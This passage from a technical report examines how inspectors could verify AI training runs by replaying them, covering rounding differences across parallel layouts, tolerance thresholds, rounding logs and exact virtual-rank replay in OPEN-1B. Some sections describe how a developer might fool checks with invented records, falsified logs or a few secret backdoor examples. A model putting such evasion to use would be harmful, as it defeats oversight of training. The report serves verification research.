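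Zhu and colleagues took two computations of the same text that agreed bit for bit, then changed a single number in one token's input to the first layer of one computation by the smallest possible amount. The model's log-probabilities for later tokens then differed by 69–91% as much as they do between the ordinary training and text-generation programs, which use different software and layouts. The difference reached those tokens through both attention and routing, but the test doesn't show how much each contributed. The result suggests that an inspector cannot assume a tiny numerical difference will have only a small effect in such a model.

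*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a debugging system that compares two training runs bit for bit. In one incident at ByteDance, a hardware fault, rather than a difference in layout, produced a single wrong bit that sent a token to the wrong group of experts. Engineers first noticed that the shapes of two tensors didn't match during the backward pass, and spent 14 days tracing the problem back by hand.

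### What pipeline parallelism changes

Pipeline parallelism mostly changes where a model's layers are computed. A chip that holds layers one to four does the same calculations for them whether layer five is on that chip or the next one, and sending a tensor between chips does not alter its bits. An inspector could therefore merge 16 pipeline stages into four and expect most of the arithmetic to stay the same. However, AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to its training software, lists the number of pipeline stages among the settings that can change results. The guide does not explain why, but there are at least three possible causes.

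One cause is the order in which each pipeline stage adds up the gradients from its micro-batches. Some schedules run all the forward passes first, then run the backward passes starting with the last micro-batch. Others start each backward pass as early as possible and keep the original order, so the running total of the gradients can differ between the two. Developers also tend to use more and smaller micro-batches when a pipeline has more stages, to keep every stage busy, which changes how the gradients are grouped in the sum.

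Shared embeddings are another cause. Many models use one matrix both to turn tokens into vectors at the start and to turn vectors into predictions at the end, so the matrix receives gradients from both ends of the model. With one pipeline stage, the software can add both contributions to a single running total as it goes through the micro-batches. With several stages, the first and last each keep a copy of the matrix and their own total, and they add the two totals at the end of the step. For two micro-batches with contributions $a_1, a_2$ from one end and $b_1, b_2$ from the other, the order of addition changes from $((a_1 + b_1) + a_2) + b_2$ to $(a_1 + a_2) + (b_1 + b_2)$.

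The last is the global gradient norm, the square root of the sum of the squares of all the gradients in the model. Developers commonly set a limit on it to keep one unusual batch from disrupting the run. Each chip adds the squares for its own part of the model, and the chips then combine their subtotals, so almost any change in how the model is split among them regroups the sum. If the norm exceeds the limit, the software multiplies every gradient by the limit divided by the norm, so a difference in the norm's last digit can affect every weight in the model.

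### The order of additions between chips

A collective is an operation in which many ranks combine or exchange data. The most important one here is the all-reduce, which can be done in several ways.

In a *ring* all-reduce, the software cuts the array of gradients into as many segments as there are ranks. Each rank sends a different segment to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the result on. After each segment has visited every rank, the finished totals go around the ring once more so that all ranks have them. Each segment starts at a different rank, so the order of additions depends on a number's position in the array. If rank 0 holds $2^{24}$ throughout and the other three ranks hold 1, a four-rank ring gives these totals:

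| The segment starts at | Order of additions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 0 | $2^{24}$, 1, 1, 1 | 16,777,216 |
| Rank 1 | 1, 1, 1, $2^{24}$ | 16,777,220 |
| Rank 2 | 1, 1, $2^{24}$, 1 | 16,777,220 |
| Rank 3 | 1, $2^{24}$, 1, 1 | 16,777,216 |

In a *tree* all-reduce, the ranks at the bottom send their numbers to a parent, which adds its own and passes the subtotal to its parent, until the rank at the top has the total and sends it back down. In *recursive doubling*, ranks exchange and add numbers in pairs, then each pair exchanges subtotals with another pair, and so on. With four ranks, this takes two rounds and gives 16,777,218, the same as the pairwise sum in the earlier example.

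On Nvidia chips, training software usually leaves collectives to the company's NCCL library. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025) analysed its source code in *Demystifying NCCL* and found that its tree branches only between servers. Inside each server, the chips form a simple chain. The library also builds two trees, arranged so that a server in the middle of one is at the edge of the other, which makes better use of the network. *Snoopie* (2026), a paper on a tool for tracing traffic between chips, also notes that a "tree" all-reduce within one server is a chain. An inspector with a single eight-chip server could select the same algorithm as the developer and still group the additions differently.

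By default, NCCL picks the algorithm for each operation while the program is running. Hu and colleagues report that the choice depends partly on the message size, the type of chip and how the machines are connected. In their tests on up to 16 servers, rings were faster for large messages and trees for small ones. *SpCCL* (2026) found rings faster for arrays of both 50 and 512 megabytes. A run may therefore use rings for its gradients and trees for small data such as the gradient norm. The number of ranks can also matter. In an early version of NCCL, the message size at which it switched from trees to rings depended on the number of ranks, according to NVIDIA's *Environment Variables*.

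Newer algorithms let network switches do some of the adding, and an inspector without such switches cannot run them. Developers can force a particular algorithm, and AMD's deterministic mode forces the ring algorithm. But NVIDIA advises against forcing an algorithm in production, because this prevents the library from choosing the fastest option. A developer who wants its runs to be checkable would have to ignore this advice or record what the library chose.

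Two runs that use the same algorithm can still add numbers in a different order. NCCL divides each array among parallel channels and then into chunks, and it sets the number of channels based on the message size and available bandwidth. These boundaries determine where in the ring each number's sum begins. The order of the ranks within the ring depends on the physical connections between chips. Zhou and colleagues describe a case at ByteDance in which two runs disagreed after a reduce-scatter (an all-reduce in which each rank receives only its own part of the total) because the connections differed. Engineers took three days to find the cause by hand. OpGuard now fixes the algorithm, the topology and the division into chunks before it compares two runs, and its developers say that runs with different trees should not be compared.

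Gradient buckets can also change the result. Training software packs the gradients of many tensors into larger arrays, called buckets, rather than starting a separate all-reduce for each tensor. It sends each bucket while the backward pass is still working on earlier layers. The bucket determines the message size, which can affect the choice of algorithm, and each gradient's position in the array, which affects where its sum begins. Rhyner and colleagues point out that the software may rebuild its buckets when the number of chips changes. The new buckets could change the totals even if every rank computed exactly the same gradients as before.

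Some libraries do not fix the order of addition at all. According to a Huawei guide, a parent node in a tree can add its children's numbers as they arrive, which is fast but can give a different result each time, or wait for all of them and add them in a set order. Deterministic reductions are off by default in Huawei's library, according to the documentation for its *HCCL_DETERMINISTIC* setting.

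### Sums inside a chip

A new layout can change the bits of the result even if no sum is split across chips. A modern training chip contains more than a hundred small processors, and a kernel normally gives each of them a rectangular tile of the output matrix. If there are too few tiles to keep the processors busy, the kernel can assign several processors to the same tile. Each then computes part of every sum in the tile, and the kernel adds the parts. This technique is called split-K, after the dimension $K$ in the matrix product. Similar kernels split attention's sum over keys.

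The software decides whether and how to split each sum based on the shapes of the matrices, and the layout determines those shapes. Suppose a chip multiplies by a matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, and the kernel computes each sum of 8,192 products without splitting it. If eight chips divide the columns, each has 1,024 columns and an eighth as many tiles. The software might now choose a kernel that computes each sum in four parts of 2,048 products. The outputs can then change even though tensor parallelism hasn't split any sum between chips. Smaller micro-batches have the same effect because they reduce the number of rows in the output.

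Rhyner and colleagues saw this with a finished model. They gave Qwen3-8B 32 general-knowledge questions and had it always choose the most probable next token, using ordinary BF16 arithmetic in deterministic mode. Repeating a question under the same conditions always gave the same answer. But when one chip processed the questions in groups of four instead of one at a time, three of the 32 answers changed. When the same groups ran on four chips, seven changed.

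Some software also chooses kernels by *autotuning*, which means timing several candidates and keeping the fastest. Timings vary, so two runs with identical layouts can end up with different kernels. Turning autotuning off, as AMD's deterministic mode does, prevents this but doesn't ensure that results match across different layouts. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) takes a stricter approach, fixing each kernel's settings according to the shape of the problem alone, and reports identical results for linear layers on three types of GPU. But a new layout changes the shapes, so the same rule may select different settings. The inspector needs either the original shapes or kernels that add numbers in the same order for every shape.

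Even following the original order of additions may not be enough if the inspector uses a different make of chip. Rhyner and colleagues point out that different vendors' chips round the intermediate results of low-precision matrix products differently, so the same order can still give different bits. Cankaya argues that an inspector needs to know the order of additions but does not need identical hardware. This holds if the inspector can imitate the original chip's rounding in software, which would be slower.

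Kernels that use *atomic additions* are worse for an inspector. In these kernels, many processors add to the same number in memory, in whatever order they finish. *DASH* (2026) attributes the non-determinism in attention's backward pass to this, and reports that the deterministic alternative can reduce the speed of that pass by up to 37.9%, so developers have a reason to avoid it. They may also use atomic additions without realising it. AMD tested a small version of DeepSeek-V4 with its deterministic settings on and found two places in the backward pass where results still varied between runs, because the settings did not affect the model's own kernels. If a developer trained with atomic additions, nobody can replay the run exactly, even on the original cluster, because there is no record of the order in which the processors finished.

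### Differences that do not come from addition

Some training recipes use dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero. The choice depends on the random numbers that each rank draws. Under tensor parallelism, ranks have to draw different numbers where they hold different slices of a tensor and the same numbers where they hold copies of it. This is easy to break, so NVIDIA tells users of its Megatron software not to reset the chip's random seed in their own data-loading code. If an inspector draws from new streams instead of restoring the original generators, different activations become zero. The resulting differences are much larger than rounding errors, and changing the order of additions cannot remove them.

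Two programs that meet Mehta's condition of gradient integrity can still produce different bits if they normalise the loss differently, with one dividing each subtotal before adding and the other dividing the total once. With 64 data-parallel copies, this choice may not affect the result, because dividing by 64 only changes the exponent in binary floating point and is normally exact. Dividing by 48 usually requires rounding, so the choice does matter with 48 copies.

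Low-precision formats raise a different problem, because how a number rounds can depend on its neighbours. In MXFP4, a 4-bit format, each block of 32 neighbouring numbers shares a scale, a power of two based on the largest number in the block. After division by the scale, each number rounds to 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. If the largest number in a block is 6, the scale is 1 and a value of 0.4 is stored as 0.5. If the largest is 0.75, the scale is 0.125, so 0.4 becomes 3.2 after division, rounds to 3, and is stored as 0.375.

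A number's stored value therefore depends on which other numbers are in its block. If each chip forms blocks within its own slice of a tensor, cutting the tensor in a new place can put a number in a different block. The blocks stay the same if every cut falls on a multiple of 32. But blocks can also run along the sequence of tokens, and micro-batches do not always end on a multiple of 32. Rhyner and colleagues solve this by assigning each number to a block by its position in the complete tensor. The same problem affects formats that use one scale for a whole tensor, if each chip calculates the scale from its own slice.

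### Which differences a fixed order can remove

Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that removing most of these differences, but not all, could still leave nearly the full mismatch. They built a system in which the training and text-generation programs give identical log-probabilities under different layouts, then restored the ordinary method for one sum at a time. Restoring only the usual tensor-parallel all-reduce, or only the usual way of combining expert outputs, brought the mismatch back to 93–98% of its original size. These tests cover the forward pass of one mixture-of-experts model, not the weights after a training step.

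The table lists what the inspector would have to keep the same. "Yes" means that, on the same type of chip, adding the same terms in the original groups and order, and rounding the subtotals as in the original run, would reproduce the original result bit for bit.

| Change in layout | What it alters | Could a fixed order restore the bits? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of data-parallel copies | Subtotals of the gradient sum, buckets, order between ranks | Yes |
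| Size of micro-batches | Subtotals of the gradient sum, matrix shapes and so kernels | Yes, including the order inside kernels |
| Tensor parallelism, split by columns | Matrix shapes; sums for input gradients in the backward pass | Yes, including the order inside kernels |
| Tensor parallelism, split by rows | Subtotals of each output and their rounding to BF16 | Yes |
| Context parallelism | Attention's sums over keys, rescalings, weight gradients | Yes, if the rescalings also happen at the original points |
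| Expert parallelism or expert placement | Which outputs share a subtotal; possibly which experts a token reaches | Yes, and routing then matches too |
| Number of pipeline stages | Order of micro-batches, shared embeddings, gradient norm | Yes |
| Collective algorithm, channels or connections | Order between ranks, which varies with position in the array | Yes, if a record of the order exists |
| Choice of kernel | Order inside a chip | Yes, except for atomic additions |
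| Random numbers per rank | Which activations become zero | No; the inspector needs the original random-number states |
| Point at which the loss is normalised | The terms of the sum and where rounding occurs | No; the division must happen at the same point |
| Borders of scaling blocks | The stored numbers themselves | No; the blocks must have the original borders |

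## Can inspectors accept an approximate match?

The simplest way to handle rounding differences is to tolerate them. The inspector replays a segment in whatever layout suits the smaller cluster and accepts it if the resulting weights are close enough to the recorded ones, as in Shavit's protocol. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced this test. Other researchers have since found ways to deceive the *Proof-of-Learning* protocol, but newer proposals still use the test alongside other checks.

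### Choosing a distance and a threshold

A raw distance is hard to interpret because it depends on how many weights the model has and how much the segment changed them. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, therefore divide it by the distance that the weights moved during the replay:

$$e = \frac{\lVert W'_{i+k} - W_{i+k} \rVert_2}{\lVert W'_{i+k} - W_i \rVert_2}$$

As before, $W_i$ and $W_{i+k}$ are the recorded weights at the start and end of the segment, and $W'_{i+k}$ is the result of the replay. The ratio is 0 if the replay is exact, and 1 if the developer never ran the segment and recorded the starting weights again. Choi and colleagues use nearly the same ratio. Jia and colleagues instead divide by the distance between two models trained separately from different starting weights, so 1 means that the replay is no closer to the record than an unrelated run would be.

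The inspector also has to choose how to combine billions of small differences into one number. The formula uses the Euclidean distance, which squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. Suppose rounding changes each of 400 billion weights by one millionth. The Euclidean distance is then 0.63. Changing only 4,000 weights gives the same distance if each changes by 0.01, which is 10,000 times as much. An inspector who also looked at the largest single difference could tell the two cases apart. Jia and colleagues tested both measures and two others. But any single number discards information, and *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that several different checkpoints can fall below the same threshold.

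The inspector needs a threshold high enough to accept honest runs but low enough to reject false ones. If each honest segment has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, an inspector who replays 60 of them has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm. The threshold therefore has to be well above the usual level of noise.

Jia and colleagues say the inspector should calibrate the threshold for each model and segment length. One of their suggestions is to set it to the average size of a few training updates. That seems too generous for checking compliance, because a record with one missing or extra step could pass.

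### Why short segments help

Rounding differences grow during a replay for two reasons. Each step adds new ones, and each step also starts from weights that are already slightly wrong, so it computes a slightly different gradient. Suppose every step adds an error of size $r$ and enlarges the existing error by 1%. After $k$ steps the total is

$$r \, \frac{1.01^k - 1}{0.01}$$

If each step adds an error of $r$ and enlarges the existing error by 1%, the total error is about 170$r$ after 100 steps and 2 million $r$ after 1,000. A tolerance that works for 100 steps may therefore be useless for 1,000, although in real training the growth rate varies and errors can also shrink.

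Jia and colleagues measured this drift on ResNet-20, a small image classifier trained for 78,000 steps. When they replayed one step at a time, the error was about 0.001 on their scale. When they repeated the whole run from the same starting weights, with the same data in the same order, the error was 0.96, which means the replay was almost as far from the original as an unrelated model. Deterministic operations reduced this error to 0.57, but did not reduce it similarly for the larger ResNet-50. Replaying segments of about 390 steps reduced the error more than using deterministic operations for the whole run.

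### How far a new layout moves a run

Few studies have measured the drift caused by layout alone. Most studies change the chip or the random seed, or repeat a run on the same machine. *MoE Pretraining* (Xin, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. Xin trained small mixture-of-experts models in nine layouts, with the same starting weights and data. The main model had 25 million parameters and trained for 1,221 steps in 32-bit arithmetic. Xin compared the models' predictions using the KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to every token.

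| What differed from the reference run | KL divergence after 8 steps | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | 0.000000004 | 0.28 |
| The last bit of one weight | 0.000000004 | 0.28 |
| A load-balancing or capacity rule applied per machine | 0.0000017 | 0.28 |
| Order of the data | 0.001 | 0.51 |
| Random seed | 0.1 | 0.35 |

By the end, a new layout had changed the predictions about 80% as much as a new seed. The models were equally good, so an inspector could not have detected the change from the loss. More importantly, an inspector can learn little about the cause of a difference from its final size. Applying a rule separately on each machine changes the mathematics of training, and after eight steps this had about 400 times the effect of a new layout. By step 64, Xin could not tell the two effects apart. An inspector could therefore have noticed the changed rule by replaying eight steps,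 but not by replaying 64.

Mixture-of-experts models drift quickly because of routing flips. In the first 16 steps, almost all the flips were between experts with nearly equal scores, but later flips also occurred where the scores were further apart. In 32-bit arithmetic, a dense model with the same number of active parameters was much more stable, ending at 12% of the difference caused by a new seed. In 16-bit arithmetic it reached 58%, so an inspector cannot rely on dense models staying close either.

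Drift also seems to be slower late in training. When Xin changed the layout at step 1,024, the KL divergence was 0.007 after the remaining 197 steps. In a run that used a different layout from the start, it was 0.07 after the first 128 steps. So the inspector may need a different threshold for each phase of training.

These experiments covered data and expert parallelism in models of up to 117 million parameters, but not tensor or pipeline parallelism. Evidence from larger models mostly concerns the loss. *AutoParallel* (2026) reports that changing the split between context and tensor parallelism shifted the loss of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 32 chips by an average of 0.82% over the last 100 of 1,000 steps. *veScale* (2025) reports much larger differences in loss, up to 1.59 in absolute terms, when other systems trained a Llama 3 model of the same size on several chips instead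 of one. These differences arose partly because those systems drew different random numbers in different layouts, so they don't show the effect of rounding alone.

Very short segments would require a lot of storage. In the 400-billion-parameter example, saving the state every 10 steps would take about 450 petabytes over the run. If training is deterministic from run to run, the developer could instead save only hashes every 10 steps, keep full checkpoints every 100 steps, and regenerate any intermediate state the inspector asks for. The original cluster would have to regenerate it, because the hashes would match only if the state were exactly the same.

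### Comparing more than the final weights

The shortest segment is a single step, and the inspector can compare its intermediate results as well as the final weights. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for bugs by comparing a distributed program with a single-chip version. The system records the output and gradients of each part of the model over one step, then compares them tensor by tensor.

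TTrace sets the thresholds by running the single-chip program twice, the second time with random changes to the input about the size of a rounding error. The effect on each tensor indicates how much difference to expect from rounding. An inspector could calibrate a replay the same way without access to the original cluster.

In tests of TTrace using BF16, a correct tensor-parallel program differed from the single-chip version by about the format's rounding limit, while two real bugs produced differences around 100 times as large. One of those bugs would have taken 4,000 steps to cause a 3% gap in the loss, but TTrace found it in one step. TTrace detected 14 bugs in total, three of them previously unknown.

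This is encouraging, but a dishonest developer might make a change much smaller than a typical bug. The mathematical argument behind the thresholds also assumes that a small change in a layer's input causes only a small change in its output. A router that picks between two nearly tied experts violates this assumption.

### SciCheck's combination of tests

SciCheck, which Nguyen and colleagues published in November 2026, combines the distance test with a statistical check of the whole run. It is meant for scientists who want to verify each other's work. The verifying scientist first trains a reference model using the same declared procedure, then checks the submitted run in two ways.

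The first check uses statistics that the submitting scientist recorded at every step, such as the loss, the size of the gradient and the shape of its distribution. A neural network trained on the reference run checks these statistics for unusual patterns. A separate test measures how much of the gradient points in a consistent direction, and another checks for stretches of statistics copied from earlier in the run.

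The second check replays 10 random segments of 50 steps each and computes the error $e$ defined above. The threshold is 10 times the largest error the verifying scientist found when replaying honest segments of the reference run, with a minimum of 0.0001.

Nguyen and colleagues tested SciCheck on three kinds of small neural network, each with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. In the dishonest runs, the trainer reversed the signs of some gradients, used corrupted training data, or skipped the last part of training and invented the record for it.

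| Model | Honest runs rejected | Dishonest runs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron | 0% | 4.4% |
| Convolutional network | 4.4% | 5.7% |
| Autoencoder | 0% | 3.7% |

SciCheck caught every run with reversed gradients or corrupted data. It accepted 31–47% of runs in which 10% of the training was invented, mostly because none of the 10 replayed segments fell in the invented part. It caught every run in which half the training was invented. Replay alone was about as accurate as both checks together. None of the statistical detectors could distinguish invented records from real ones, because the invented statistics were copies of real ones with a little noise added.

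Honest replays of the convolutional network were noisy because its operations did not give identical bits each time, so the calibrated threshold ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. A threshold of 0.84 accepts recorded weights that differ from the replayed ones by almost as much as the weights changed over the whole segment. One invented run passed even though the inspector replayed a partly false segment. The scientist had computed only 35 of the segment's 50 steps, which gave an error of 0.58, below the threshold of 0.65.

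In its current form, SciCheck would not suit a small inspector cluster. Verification takes 1.5 to 2.3 times the resources of training the model again, mainly because of the reference run. The replays themselves take less than 1.5 seconds, but the models tested were about a million times smaller than the one in the earlier example. Nguyen and colleagues did not test changes of layout or false records that developers design to pass the replay.

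### What a tolerance can miss

A tolerance should be enough to answer questions about large amounts of computation or data. If the developer never ran a segment, $e$ is close to 1, and it should be far lower for an honest replay of a short segment. Inspectors can also detect broad changes to the data. Choi and colleagues secretly added data to one segment while training GPT-2. Adding 50% more text from the same source, or 5% more from a different one (code from GitHub), made the weights move noticeably further than in an honest segment. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, changing the order of the data moved the final weights about 120 times as far as changing the type of chip.

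That margin depends on the model and the segment's length. In Xin's mixture-of-experts runs, a new data order had about 250,000 times the effect of a new layout after eight steps, but less than twice the effect by the end. An inspector of such a model should therefore keep the segments short, even for broad questions about data.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, object that these methods could miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. They argue that a developer can insert one with a few training examples, and that only replays that match to the last bit can rule this out. Choi and colleagues concede that their tests cannot detect a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, and so cannot reliably find backdoors.

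Xin's results support the objection for long segments. If changing the last bit of one weight eventually has as much effect as changing the layout, a tolerance wide enough for the layout will also hide the effect of a few extra examples. It is less clear whether the objection holds over one or two steps. Replacing one of 2,000 sequences in a batch changes the average gradient by 1/2,000 of the difference between the two sequences' gradients. None of these studies measured whether this change is larger than the rounding noise, which depends on the number format and on how much individual gradients vary.

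Committing to the data and its order before training also helps. Under Choi and colleagues' scheme, changing even one bit of one example changes the whole order, so the developer cannot replace a suspicious example afterwards and keep the rest of the record. The inspector can search the declared data for examples that might create a backdoor.

Committing to the data helps, but the commitment covers only the data that the developer declares. If the developer secretly trains on a few other examples, the inspector's replay leaves them out, and the inspector still has to notice a small difference in the weights.

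Exact matching would close this gap only for the segments that the inspector replays, and random replays usually miss fraud confined to a few segments. Even if the secret examples were spread over 20 of the 9,400 segments in the earlier case, 60 exact replays would miss them about 88% of the time. Donaghy and colleagues propose publishing everything and letting many volunteers each check a few steps until they have covered the whole run. That suits an open model, but a government inspecting a secret run would have to do all the checking itself.

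Replaying short segments and accepting matches within a calibrated tolerance seems good enough for an agreement that limits computation or bans broad kinds of training data. To rule out backdoors, the inspector needs exact replays and some way to cover nearly every step.

### Recording which way the numbers were rounded

*Optimistic Verifiable Training* describes how to get exact matches from chips that add numbers in different orders. The developer calculates in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds the output of each layer to 32 bits, in both the forward and backward passes. Two chips usually disagree only in the last digits of the 64-bit result, so rounding removes the difference.

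Rounding fails to make the developer's and inspector's results match when a result lies almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers. To illustrate with whole numbers, if the developer's chip gets 2.4999 and the inspector's gets 2.5001, the first rounds down to 2 and the second rounds up to 3. To prevent this, the developer logs that it rounded down, and the inspector also rounds down to 2.

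The developer records a rounding direction only when its result is close enough to a halfway point, and otherwise writes "ignore". Copying every direction would cause errors. If the developer gets 3.0001 and the inspector gets 2.9999, both round to 3, but the developer rounded down, and rounding the inspector's 2.9999 down would give 2. For this method to work, the two chips' results must always differ by much less than the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers.

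The researchers tested the method on three types of Nvidia chip, using every pairing of developer and inspector. They trained ResNet-50, with 23 million parameters, for 100 passes through 50,000 images, and fine-tuned GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, on Shakespeare. The developer's and inspector's final weights were identical in every case. Rounding without the log did not prevent the runs from diverging, but the inspector had to correct only about 25 values per step for ResNet-50 and 21 for GPT-2.

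The developer cannot easily predict which values those will be, so it has to log all of them. Each entry has three possible values, so five entries fit in one byte. After compression, the logs took up 96 MB per step for ResNet-50 and 20 MB for GPT-2. For comparable accuracy, *Proof-of-Learning* would require saving GPT-2's training record at every step, which would take 2.78 GB per step. The prototype also made each step take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the inspector.

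The logs would be enormous for a frontier model. The 400-billion-parameter example has 126 layers and passes 16,384 numbers per token between them. Even if the developer logged only one tensor per layer in each direction, each step's log would have 66 trillion entries and take up about 13 TB, nearly three times the size of a checkpoint. If the original run was deterministic, the developer could wait until the inspector had chosen the segments, then repeat only those and write the logs. Each 100-step segment would still need about 1.3 petabytes. Training in 64-bit arithmetic would also be an obstacle, because AI chips are much slower at it than at 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic.

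A dishonest developer could falsify some of the rounding directions in the log. But a false entry has an effect only where the inspector's own result is close to a halfway point, and it changes only the last digit of that number. The developer would still have to train on the declared data, so it would have much less freedom than under a distance threshold.

Nobody has yet shown that the method works when the developer and inspector use different numbers of chips. All the published tests compared one chip with one chip, and the researchers left distributed training for future work. In principle, the log could also correct differences caused by a new layout, because it can correct any small enough difference, whatever the cause. But the developer's chips would have to exchange their subtotals in 64-bit form, because rounding them to BF16 first would create differences far too large for the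 log to correct. They would also have to label each log entry by its position in the complete tensor, so that an inspector who divides the tensor differently could find it.

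## Can a small cluster imitate the original layout exactly?

An inspector can avoid most of these differences by keeping the original layout and running it on fewer chips. Each of the developer's ranks becomes a *virtual rank*, and each chip runs several virtual ranks in turn. In the earlier eight-chip example, an inspector with two chips would run four virtual ranks on each chip, and each virtual rank would compute the gradient for four sequences. The inspector would then add the eight subtotals in the same order as the original all-reduce. The subtotals and the total would have the same bits as in the original run.

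The arithmetic is the same as in the original step, so the replay takes longer only because fewer chips share the work. The hard part is knowing and repeating every grouping and order from the original step. EasyScale, a 2023 system, used a similar idea to let data-parallel runs change size. The most complete example for audits is OPEN-1B, a 1.6-billion-parameter language model that the company Gensyn published in September 2026.

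### How an auditor replays a step of OPEN-1B

Gensyn trained OPEN-1B on 48 H100 chips, in six nodes of eight. Each node held one copy of the training state, divided among its eight chips by sharded data parallelism. For most of the run, each step processed 4.7 million tokens in 288 micro-batches, six per chip.

The cluster added up gradients at three levels. Each chip added the gradients of its own micro-batches, the eight chips in a node combined their totals with a reduce-scatter, and the six nodes combined theirs with an all-reduce. Donaghy and colleagues released a program that does the same on a single device. It works through virtual ranks 0 to 47, one node at a time:

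1. For each virtual rank, it runs the six micro-batches in order, multiplies each gradient by 1/6 and adds it to the rank's total.
2. It adds the rank's total to a running total for the node. The ranks come in ascending order, so the sum is $((g_0 + g_1) + g_2) + \dots + g_7$. After the eighth rank, it multiplies the node's total by 1/8.
3. It passes the result to a procedure called Treefold, which adds the six nodes' gradients in the same pairs as the cluster did, and multiplies the final sum by 1/6.
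4. The optimizer updates the weights.

The nodes' all-reduce used recursive doubling, so if $G_0$ to $G_5$ are the gradients of the six nodes, the total is

$$((G_0 + G_1) + (G_2 + G_3)) + (G_4 + G_5)$$

An auditor could store all six gradients and add them at the end, but Treefold needs less space. It adds two partial sums as soon as they cover the same number of nodes, in the same way that binary counting carries a digit:

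| Node just finished | Additions | Partial sums kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | $G_0$ |
| 1 | $G_0 + G_1 = G_{01}$ | $G_{01}$ |
| 2 | None | $G_{01}$, $G_2$ |
| 3 | $G_2 + G_3 = G_{23}$, then $G_{01} + G_{23} = G_{0123}$ | $G_{0123}$ |
| 4 | None | $G_{0123}$, $G_4$ |
| 5 | $G_4 + G_5 = G_{45}$ | $G_{0123}$, $G_{45}$ |
| End | $G_{0123} + G_{45}$ | Total |

The program needs at most three of these arrays at once, two stored and one just finished. Each takes up 6.4 GB in 32-bit numbers, so together they take up at most 19 GB instead of 39 GB. The saving grows with the number of nodes. Eight nodes need four arrays, and 64 would need seven. The program also writes idle arrays to disk, so memory holds only the two it is adding.

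The replay's averages must also match the original's. To average six values, an ordinary processor divides their sum by six and rounds correctly, while Nvidia's software multiplies the sum by a rounded value of 1/6. The results can differ in the last digit. For example, with three significant digits, 3 divided by 3 is 1, but 1/3 rounds to 0.333, and 3 times 0.333 is 0.999. Donaghy and colleagues therefore multiply by the same stored reciprocal on the cluster and in the replay.

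An auditor of another run might have to nest these loops differently. OPEN-1B's chips finished all their micro-batches before exchanging gradients, but some training software exchanges them after every micro-batch to save memory. To replay such a run, the auditor would have to process the first micro-batch of every virtual rank before starting any rank's second.

### Replacing NCCL's reduce-scatter

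Donaghy and colleagues could not use NCCL's reduce-scatter, because its order of addition changes with the layout. When they instead added the eight chips' gradients on one device, the result matched NCCL's to about one part in 100 billion but was not bit-for-bit identical.

The replacement separates communication from arithmetic. Each chip first sends every other chip in the node the piece of the gradient that the recipient is responsible for. This step only copies numbers, so it cannot change them. Each chip then holds eight versions of its own piece, one from each rank, and adds them in order from rank 0 to rank 7, a sum that a single device can easily repeat.

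If the developer records a collective's algorithm, rank order, channels and chunk boundaries, an inspector can write a program for a single device that adds the same numbers in the same order, even if that order depends on how the chips were connected. Donaghy and colleagues argue that a single device cannot replay such a collective, which seems too strong. The program needs more storage for a ring than for a tree, because in a ring each segment of the array starts at a different rank. For a segment that starts at rank 40 of 64, the inspector has to keep the gradients of ranks 0 to 39 separate until it has added ranks 40 to 63.

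In the 400-billion-parameter example, one 32-bit gradient takes 1.6 TB. With 64 copies of the model, the inspector would have to store about 50 TB of separate gradients for a ring, compared with 11 TB for Treefold. The inspector could instead run the virtual ranks twice, starting each segment's sum at the right rank on the first pass and finishing it on the second. This would double the computation but require storing only one running total.

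### A data stream that does not depend on the number of ranks

Many data loaders, including ByteDance's, can produce different batches when the number of ranks changes. OPEN-1B's loader avoids this by putting all the data in order before dividing it. Three kinds of random generator, seeded only by constants of the run, determine which source supplies the next document, the order of files within each source, and the order of documents within each file. The loader joins the documents into one stream and cuts it into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens, enough for 4,096 predictions.

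Each step uses a fixed range of windows. With $R$ ranks, window $m$ goes to rank $m \bmod R$. To resume the stream, an auditor needs only a small record of the documents used so far, the number of passes through each source, the state of the generator that chooses sources, and any unfinished window.

The loader guarantees the same batch on any number of ranks, but not the same micro-batches. In the main part of the run, each step had 1,152 windows. If they are numbered from the start of the step, the first micro-batch on rank 5 of 48 would contain windows 5, 53, 101 and 149. With only eight ranks, it would contain windows 5, 13, 21 and 29. The chips would then add the gradients in different groups, so the auditor has to run the loader as if there were still 48 ranks.

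Zephon, a data loader described in PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026), also keeps each step's whole batch identical when the number of chips changes, as long as the data recipe stays fixed. An exact replay would still need to divide that batch into the same micro-batches as the original run.

### Matching bits on different makes of chip

OPEN-1B's auditors can use Nvidia chips, Apple chips or ordinary processors because Gensyn wrote its own library of operations, RepOps. RepOps adds numbers in the same order on every type of hardware and removes several differences unrelated to order. It also supports Verde, Gensyn's system for resolving disputes over machine-learning computations.

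The *fused multiply-add* is one reason results can differ between chips. Many chips can compute $a \times b + c$ either in one instruction that rounds once or in two instructions that each round. For example, on a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1.01 times 1.01 is 1.0201, which rounds to 1.02. Subtracting 1.02 then gives 0, whereas a fused instruction gives 0.0001. Compilers choose differently on different chips, so RepOps always uses two instructions.

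Chips also differ in how they handle *subnormals*, numbers so close to zero that the format stores them with fewer digits. Apple's graphics chips replace them with zero, so RepOps does the same on every chip. RepOps computes each random number directly from the seed and a position in the sequence, so the result does not depend on which chip computes it. OPEN-1B used no dropout, but in a run that did, this method would save an inspector from restoring a separate random number generator for every original rank.

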